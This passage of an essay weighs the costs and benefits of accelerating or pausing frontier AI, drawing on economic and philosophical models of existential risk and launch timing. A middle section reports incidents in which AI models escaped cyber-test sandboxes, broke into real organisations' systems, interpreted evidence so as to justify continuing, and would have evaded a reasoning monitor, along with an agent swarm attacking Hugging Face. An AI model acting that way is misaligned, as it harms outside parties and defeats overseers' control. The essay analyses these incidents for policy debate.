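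In their numerical example, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay to all technology lowers it by less than a tenth of a point. If the year were used to cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, the benefit would be roughly ten times the loss. With a background hazard of 1% a year instead, the benefit and the loss would roughly cancel out.

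The example covers state risk, which comes from living with a given level of technology. Much of the danger from AI may instead be transition risk, which comes from developing something new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly transition risk as proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time development takes, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is above 1, faster development increases the total risk. Thinking that researchers need time to study one model before they build the next implies that ζ is above 1 for AI.

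Good policy can raise that threshold. If governments respond ideally and are already restricting dangerous technology, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the example. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates how cheaply one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against accidents at many laboratories, but each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

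The newest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". It adds, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that growth can be too fast if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

All these results assume that every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple case in which a partial speed-up is disastrous. Suppose safety improves on its own schedule, so that the hazard equals A/(1 + t)², where t is time in years. If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, humanity may survive, but if it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. Speeding up AI while alignment research continues at its old pace looks more like this case than like uniform progress. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* argues that if safe AI takes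 ten steps, taking them in five years is safer than taking them in twenty, but this overlooks the difference between partial and uniform speed-ups and is right only if the danger lies mainly in the time between steps.

The assumption of sensible policy is also doubtful. A *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, when new technology is the more likely source. The later model does tie risk to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it escapes the objection. But it leaves unresolved a problem raised in a comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy would overturn their conclusion. They also say their paper doesn't argue against regulating risky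 technology, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world in their model safer.

### If someone will build it anyway

In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the choice between developing AI faster or slower is largely an illusion, because an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They point out that two people on different continents discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that the US patent office received filings for two nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

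They argue that people can turn down a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one with overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons. They consider one generation of restraint on human cloning weak evidence against this, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an edge.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people often leave useful inventions unused. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Renewable energy became competitive with fossil fuels because governments and investors had supported it for years. Drago also objects that nobody could refute the claim, because its defenders can always call an abandoned technology unimportant. Renewables show that people can steer technology, but they did it by developing a substitute. Drago hopes that AI that assists workers will be the substitute for AI that replaces them, but it is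 far from clear that such tools would stay competitive.

Barnett and colleagues concede, however, that barriers can delay a technology, and supporters of a pause are asking for a delay. A delay is worthwhile if researchers use the time to make AI safer. The claim that AI is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the argument that building it sooner would save lives. If rivals would build the same AI on the same date whatever one company did, that company's pace would not change how many people died. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation for its medical benefits, so they must believe that the date can move. The part of their argument that survives is the worry that a delay by one developer or country would give the lead to another, such as China.

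### Would the end come sooner too?

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that bringing progress forward has lasting value at all. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and morals all one year ahead of where they would have been. He draws quality of life as a curve that rises over time, and measures the value of the future by the area under it. The effect of the burst then depends on whether humanity's end moves too:

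- If the end date is fixed, humanity loses a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final quality.
- If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses a year at today's quality and gains nothing.

Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. An asteroid or the death of the sun would come on a fixed date, whereas a war fought with some future weapon would come sooner if people invented the weapon sooner. Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely, and does not claim that progress is bad. He objects that economists miss the question by letting their models run for ever, which leaves out what is lost if faster progress also brings an earlier end.

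If the danger is state risk, which comes from time spent at a vulnerable stage, moving through that stage faster makes an early end to humanity less likely, so the speed-up has lasting value. If the danger is transition risk with ζ = 1, Ord's objection applies in full, because humanity faces the same dangers in the same order, only earlier.

Progress might also lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, but Ord replies that there isn't much natural risk to remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural causes ending humanity in any given year is less than one in 870,000.

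Someone with a person-affecting view can accept Ord's reasoning and still want speed, because people alive today gain from earlier cures even if civilisation ends in the year 9,999 instead of 10,000. Ord considers a similar reply from economists who give less weight to later generations, and calls it "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". The person-affecting argument also fails if the end would come within the lifetimes of people alive now, as many people who fear AI expect.

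Advocates of progress can instead argue for advancing only the safe or protective kinds. Ord is open to this, but points out that if advancing everything is harmful and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even more harmful. He suspects that moral and institutional progress would be the best kinds to advance, and that it might even be better to delay science, technology and economic growth.

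## What could be gained by going slower?

People who want to slow AI down usually want time for researchers to study today's models before companies build stronger ones, for governments to learn more before taking steps they cannot reverse, or for laws and workers to adjust. A separate philosophical argument is that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it slightly raises the chance of survival.

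### Safety research is behind

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, or pursues intended goals by means they would reject. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. According to the report, the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, and the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little damage. The company thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and it expects safeguards such as monitoring to prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic rated the risk "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's previous report rated it "very low".

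Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR. They asked whether the risk was low as of July and whether Anthropic's reasoning showed that it was. Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

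Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

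This verdict supports a slowdown even though it rates the risk as low. If models are safe mainly because they cannot do enough harm, they become less safe as they improve, and METR's time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. METR reached a similar judgment about AI that does AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check such judgments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers.

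The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence. Developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated network. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into the systems of real organisations. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

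Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it changed its view after a longer investigation. Its researchers replayed the most serious case, which involved Mythos 5, and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the case because it would have accepted that reasoning.

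However, the models stayed within the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything or to coordinate with other agents. It also thinks that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents. The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet predict how their models will behave, but much weaker evidence that the models have hostile aims.

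The best reply to this argument is that safety researchers learn most from the most advanced systems, so slowing development also slows safety work. Anthropic's results partly support this, since its models' behaviour improved while the company kept releasing new ones. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

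But Anthropic suspects that the improvement came from better training tasks, which do not obviously require a more capable model. The fourth incident is even harder to reconcile with the reply. Anthropic found this January incident only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. For seven months, nobody had examined important evidence that the company held about an existing model. Hiring more people would help with the backlog, but some of the work has to happen in sequence. Researchers must notice a failure, find its cause, change the training and then see whether the new model behaves better.

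### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei argues that the 2023 proposal for a pause came too early because researchers could learn so little from the models of that time. He says that studying their alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face changed Amodei's mind. The attack did little damage, but the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and Amodei reasons that an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He does not treat the attack as one company's failure, because Anthropic and others had similar, milder incidents. OpenAI had already responded by announcing on August 18 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems,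 according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

His reasoning implies that a slowdown is most useful after models become capable enough to teach researchers about a danger and before they become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If the time horizon doubles four times between those two points, researchers would have about 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling. At seven months per doubling, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, they would have 28. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed both points by six months without lengthening the time between them.

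So Amodei can consistently reject the pause proposed in 2023 and support pacing today. But his objection applies only to alignment research. The letter also called for shared safety rules and independent auditors, and work on those could have started without more capable models. Nobody knows where the second point lies, and anyone who waits for the most informative models may start too late.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

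Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions such as developing a wilderness, which people can postpone but cannot undo.

Suppose a government can allow a powerful AI system now or one period later. The system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings a benefit of 10 in the first period and 100 in the second. Otherwise it causes permanent damage of 500.

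| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 110 | −500 | 49 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then build only if safe | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Waiting is much better than building now if the government learns whether the system is safe, even though building now has an expected value well above zero. The information raises the expected value by 50, the difference between the last two rows, and the delay lowers it by only 9. If the test never rejects a safe system, it only has to catch more than 18% of dangerous ones for waiting to be better than building now.

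This result depends on the damage being irreversible. If the government could switch off a dangerous system after damage of only 20, building now would be worth 97, compared with 90 for waiting, and would be the quickest way to learn whether the system is dangerous. The argument therefore supports delaying only those uses of AI that cannot be reversed. An employer can withdraw a bad customer-service program within a day, but a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back from people who have copied them, and nobody could undo the loss of control over a superintelligence.

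Waiting does irreversible harm too, since people die in the meantime whom a cure might have saved. Nor does waiting by itself produce information. If researchers can find out whether a system is safe only by building it, building now is worth more than waiting (49 versus 40). The case for delay is strongest when they can learn from weaker models or limited trials, as they evidently can to some extent.

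### Institutions and jobs

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

The European Union's AI Act shows how much faster AI can advance than legislation. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best models would double 11 times in 40 months.

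Workers also adjust slowly, so the same total change can do much more harm if it happens quickly. If a career lasts 40 years, roughly 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year. An occupation can shrink at that rate, halving in about 27 years, without anyone losing a job. If it halves in five years, it shrinks by 13% a year, and employers have to dismiss people. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms lost about a quarter of their earnings in the long term.

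This is a good argument for slowing deployment but a weaker one for slowing frontier development, since employers could still adopt existing models during a pause in training. Edward Hughes, an AI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, gives a reason to slow frontier development too. He argues that society benefits from AI only if people understand how large numbers of users and systems affect one another, and that this understanding "takes time to acquire". If models change every few months, researchers are always studying the social effects of an old one.

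Governments might also waste the time. For most of the more than three years since the 2023 letter, independent evaluation inside AI companies made little progress. It advanced quickly in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. This suggests that institutions respond more to alarming events than to extra time. A slowdown that ends when developers meet stated safety conditions is less open to this objection than one with a fixed end date, because developers who waste the time have to wait longer. Amodei's November legislative proposals combine such conditions with speed limits.

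### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known argument that safety matters far more than speed. It begins with a calculation that seems to favour speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumes that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of each star to run 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans count, and each star supports 10 billion of them, the loss is still about 10¹⁴ lives a second.

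But extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay would lose only those from the years of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million, so Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The estimates of computing power hardly affect this conclusion, because they scale both losses equally.

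The conclusion depends much more on Bostrom's ethics. He assumes a form of utilitarianism that adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, gives people in the distant future the same weight as people today, and counts creating a happy life as a gain. Someone with a person-affecting view rejects that last assumption. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that such a view gives speed much more weight, and his recent paper explores that case.

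Bostrom also has to assume that humanity will be fairly safe once it survives the present danger. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) considers what happens if the risk never falls. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century. Eliminating this century's risk would then add only one century of life on average, because the next century would be just as dangerous. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would add five years. Bostrom's figure therefore holds only if the danger from AI is temporary, perhaps because a well-aligned superintelligence protects people from later threats.

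Even then, other dangers limit how long it makes sense to wait. At the 0.1% yearly hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, ten years of waiting would cancel out a gain of one percentage point. If natural disasters were the only danger, at their upper limit of one in 870,000 a year, that would take about 8,700 years. The figure of ten million years reflects how much survival is worth on Bostrom's assumptions, but it is a poor guide to policy. The argument still favours waiting a year or two over rushing, provided the delay reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds from other sources. Less extreme assumptions would require a separate calculation of how long to wait.

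### Losing the lead

A delay could also increase the risk from AI itself if a less careful developer overtakes the one that slows down. Suppose a careful company is ahead, and its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company hurries and a 5% chance if it takes an extra year. A careless rival's system would have a 20% chance. If only the first system finished could cause a catastrophe, the extra year reduces the risk only when the careful company has more than a two-in-three chance of still finishing first.

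This objection is strongest against a careful company or country that slows down alone. If its rival slows down too, the careful one keeps its lead and the rival may also become safer. Being first also matters less if later systems are equally dangerous, because the careful one would have to protect the world from its rival's AI as well as make its own safe.

The objection can also justify almost any speed. Amodei believes that a company at the frontier has more power to raise safety standards across the industry, but he concedes that its lead also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, about Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei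 replied that the deals and spending were ordinary business from before his call for pacing, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment better.

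## How long a delay would be worth its cost?

Several researchers have built models that weigh the losses from delaying superintelligence against the risk of launching it too early. The most detailed is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single launch that either succeeds or kills everyone. He acknowledges that real development would probably be more gradual, but a single launch makes the trade-off easier to calculate.

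### Now or never

Suppose a government has to choose between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would reverse ageing and lower everyone's death rate to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability P of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, so P must be below about 97%.

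More generally, let m₀ be the yearly hazard rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

P < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With a constant hazard rate m, life expectancy is 1/m, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

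Bostrom told one critic that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, because the rule shows only that launching would raise life expectancy. The rule also leaves out waiting, which is better than launching at a 97% risk if safety is improving at all.

### Choosing a date

Now suppose that safety research steadily lowers the risk, so that the probability of catastrophe at time t is P₀e^(−st). Here P₀ is the risk today and s is the rate of safety progress. If s is 0.1, the risk falls by about 10% a year. The life expectancy of someone alive today, if the launch happens at time t, is

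E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−st)) / m₁

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by life expectancy afterwards. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

In his appendix, Bostrom solves the same condition for the date, which gives t = (1/s) × ln[P₀(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]. If the risk is already below the threshold, the best date is now.

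With a starting risk of 50%, the results are:

- At s = 1, the threshold is 2.4% and the best wait is about 3 years.
- At s = 0.1, the threshold is 19% and the best wait is about 9.5 years.
- At s = 0.01, the threshold is 69%, so the best time to launch is immediately.

Fast safety progress makes the best wait short because the work is soon done. Slow progress also favours an early launch, because people die faster than the risk falls. If the risk falls by 1% a year (s = 0.01), a year of waiting cuts a 50% risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of the population dies. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is always under ten years, and it is longest when the risk falls by about 8% a year. Longer waits require a higher starting risk. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31 years (Bostrom's table misprints this as 14).

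The threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk. At s = 0.1, an optimist and a pessimist should both launch when the risk falls to 19%, but the pessimist will have to wait longer. Missing the best date by a few years does not change life expectancy much. With a starting risk of 50% and s = 0.1, it is 700 years with an immediate launch and 899 with a launch on the best date. Launching five years too early reduces the 899 by 43 years, and five years too late reduces it by 26. Even a 27-year wait is better than launching immediately.

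### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. The table shows the best waits, with each row keeping the changes from the row above.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| Future years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
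| Life after the launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | none |
| People are cautious about gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting matters so much because most of the benefit lies centuries away. Discounted at 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 33 years in present terms, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18. A successful launch then less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, instead of multiplying it by 35, and the now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

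The better life would be after the launch, the less time people should wait for it, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, they would still want to maximise their chance of reaching it. With 3% discounting and a risk falling 10% a year, they should wait while the risk is above 34%. Once the difference in quality is large, discounting also starts to shorten the wait, because impatient people dislike putting off the better life.

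To account for caution, Bostrom uses a value from health economics under which doubling a person's remaining years makes them 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, but would accept the gamble if the chance of winning were above 60%. Many people would surely demand better odds, and for them the best wait is longer. Even at Bostrom's level of caution, if the risk starts at 50% or more and falls 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 21%.

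### Hurry, then pause

Because safety progress is unlikely to be steady, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases, one before AGI is ready and one when developers have it but hold it back. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then study and adjust the real system and use it to help with safety work. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of that phase, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more, and 2% a year after that. At these rates, the risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, and by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five if the rate is 5%.

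If AGI were ready today, the best pause in Bostrom's first scenario would be 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. If AGI were ten years away and safety improved by 5% a year until then, the best pause would be about four months for a starting risk of 20% and 1.3 years for 50% or more. Most of these pauses end when Bostrom assumed that safety progress slows down, so the results are good evidence that a pause should last about as long as the windfall but don't show how long that would be.

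Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase. In one example, that phase would normally take five years, with safety improving by 5% a year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years. If it starts at 80%, it is better to take all five years and then pause for another 2.2. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning a fast first phase followed by a pause.

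The advice to hurry and then pause assumes that developers who hurry can also stop. If competition is driving the hurry, they may not have time to pause, and Bostrom himself thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead. He and Amodei agree that researchers learn most from very capable systems, but Amodei thinks today's models are already good enough to learn from. If he is right, some of that learning can happen now, which weakens the case for hurrying towards a later pause.

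The best pause also depends on how likely people are to die while waiting. If nearly finished AI helped people build new weapons and the death rate doubled, the best pause in the first scenario, at 20% risk, would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months. Better medicine without AGI, by contrast, is a reason to go slower. If it ended ageing before AGI arrived, the best pause at 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

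In another version, developers do not know how dangerous their system is. They consider seven risk levels between 1% and 99% equally likely, and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes four tests out of five. In the first scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The overall gain is never more than 4% because the tests are weak, and a test that reliably caught dangerous systems would be worth far more.

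### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Work may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes that the rules exempt, where there is less oversight. If chips and methods keep improving, a compute overhang builds up. Governments may also create powers of surveillance and control that they later abuse.

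A temporary pause could also become permanent. Some people would die waiting for the launch, but those who decide its date are seldom very old or very ill, so they may personally gain from postponing it again whenever the date arrives.

Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but is more likely to bring bureaucracy or push work into the military. An international ban could stop military development too, but it would be the hardest to end, since development could not continue in any country. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed time and letting inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

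Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these harms are. One reader objected that several of them, such as secret development elsewhere, are ways of failing to pause, and would leave the world no worse off than if nobody had tried. That is only partly right, because moving the work to a less careful developer can make it more dangerous. Bostrom's list also omits the side effects of haste. He does mention that even a failed campaign for a pause could have the benefit of leading governments and companies to fund more safety research as an alternative.

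### The old and the young

The best launch date differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50% and s = 0.1, the formula gives a wait of 13 years for someone with 60 years left and no wait for someone with eight. Poor, sick or unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore set an earlier date.

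This depends on who counts as badly off. If people have had a full life by about 70, and later years add little, the old have less at stake and the young could lose most of what matters to them. The best date would then be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because old age would no longer bring illness and decline. He also cites Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues (1998), who interviewed hospital patients aged 80 and over. They found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

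That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they are entitled to put younger people's lives at risk. In the surgery comparison, the patient accepts a risk to themselves, whereas a launch for the benefit of people with eight years left would also risk children's lives.

### If humanity's survival is what counts

Bostrom cites an earlier model by Binder (2021), *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which aims to maximise humanity's chance of survival instead of the life expectancy of people alive today. Waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, such as war and engineered diseases, at a yearly hazard λ (lambda). Launching superintelligence ends those dangers if it succeeds and ends humanity if it fails. The chance of survival is

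e^(−λt) × (1 − P₀e^(−st))

It is highest when P = λ/(λ + s). This is nearly the same as Bostrom's rule, with the yearly risk of human extinction in place of the yearly risk that a person dies. The difference in the answers comes mostly from the size of that number. A person's hazard is 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model, while Binder's example uses 0.1% for humanity. Starting from a 50% risk, the two rules give these results:

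| Rate of safety progress (s) | Best for the life expectancy of people alive today | Best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years, launch at 2.4% risk | 6 years, launch at 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years, launch at 19% | 39 years, launch at 1% |
| 0.01 | no wait, launch at 50% | 170 years, launch at 9% |

On both views, some delay is worthwhile when safety progress is fast. They differ most when progress is slow, which is what many people who want a ban expect. Even under Binder's rule, the waits are far shorter than the ten million years in "Astronomical Waste", because here the background danger accumulates over time.

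Binder also points out that a government afraid for its own survival would use a higher hazard than humanity as a whole. With a hazard of 1% a year and s = 0.1, it would launch once the risk fell to 9%, rather than waiting for 1%. A new safety technique that cuts the risk from 15% to 5% could therefore lead that government to launch while humanity would still gain from waiting, so sharing the technique might increase the total danger.

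### Wealth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for wealth. He supposes that AI raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. An American life-year is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Under these assumptions, people should keep using AI until a life-year is worth 10 times yearly consumption, because 10 is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

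How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three total risk of extinction. At γ = 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. At γ = 1.5, the common estimate, Jones's formula gives 8 years and a risk of 8%. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all, because they should then stop at a ratio of 5 and the ratio is already 6.

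In a second model, the risk comes only once, when people adopt AI. Before that, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking for different benefits.

| γ | Incomes grow 10% a year | Infinite income immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

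When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become. At γ = 2 or 3, Americans are already close to that limit, so even infinite income is worth only a small risk. Longer life is different because it makes up for possible death with more life. Halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of about 25%, so at γ = 2 or 3 it accounts for most of the last column. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the case for accepting a large risk depends on AI making people live much longer, and that faster economic growth alone does not come close to justifying one.

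In Jones's model, if future generations count almost as much as the present one, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls to 3% when AI brings only infinite income, but rises to 91% when it also halves the death rate. The second result looks absurd, since it means that caring more about future generations justifies taking a greater risk with their existence. It happens because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year, doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% risk. Both examples assume that people must take the gamble now or never live longer. If they could get the same benefit later at a lower risk, refusing today would only delay it.

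Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the danger can't be reduced any further, and that his limits apply only then. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but he considers it one part of a more plausible view. He left the analysis of existential risk for future work that "might never get done."

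Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Bostrom's paper that living people want their children to do well and the world not to end, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. Bostrom agreed, but replied that concern for children is a reason to launch later while concern for parents is a reason to launch earlier, and that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in the analysis he had postponed. His reply about families is reasonable, but the postponed analysis could change the answer completely.

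Another commenter calculated how much concern for future generations would lengthen the best delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, people who care only about their own lifespans do best by waiting eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, so even a modest concern for the future justifies a much longer delay.

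Oliver Habryka, also commenting on the paper, called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for social decisions, because earlier generations who followed it would have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who might exist in future millennia. That may be true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

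A related objection is that, in these models, a 97% chance that everyone dies is just as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, yet the gamble is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to advance, and that some people also object to unequal outcomes. Jones concedes that many people do not consider the two risks equivalent, and that accounting for this could lower his limits.

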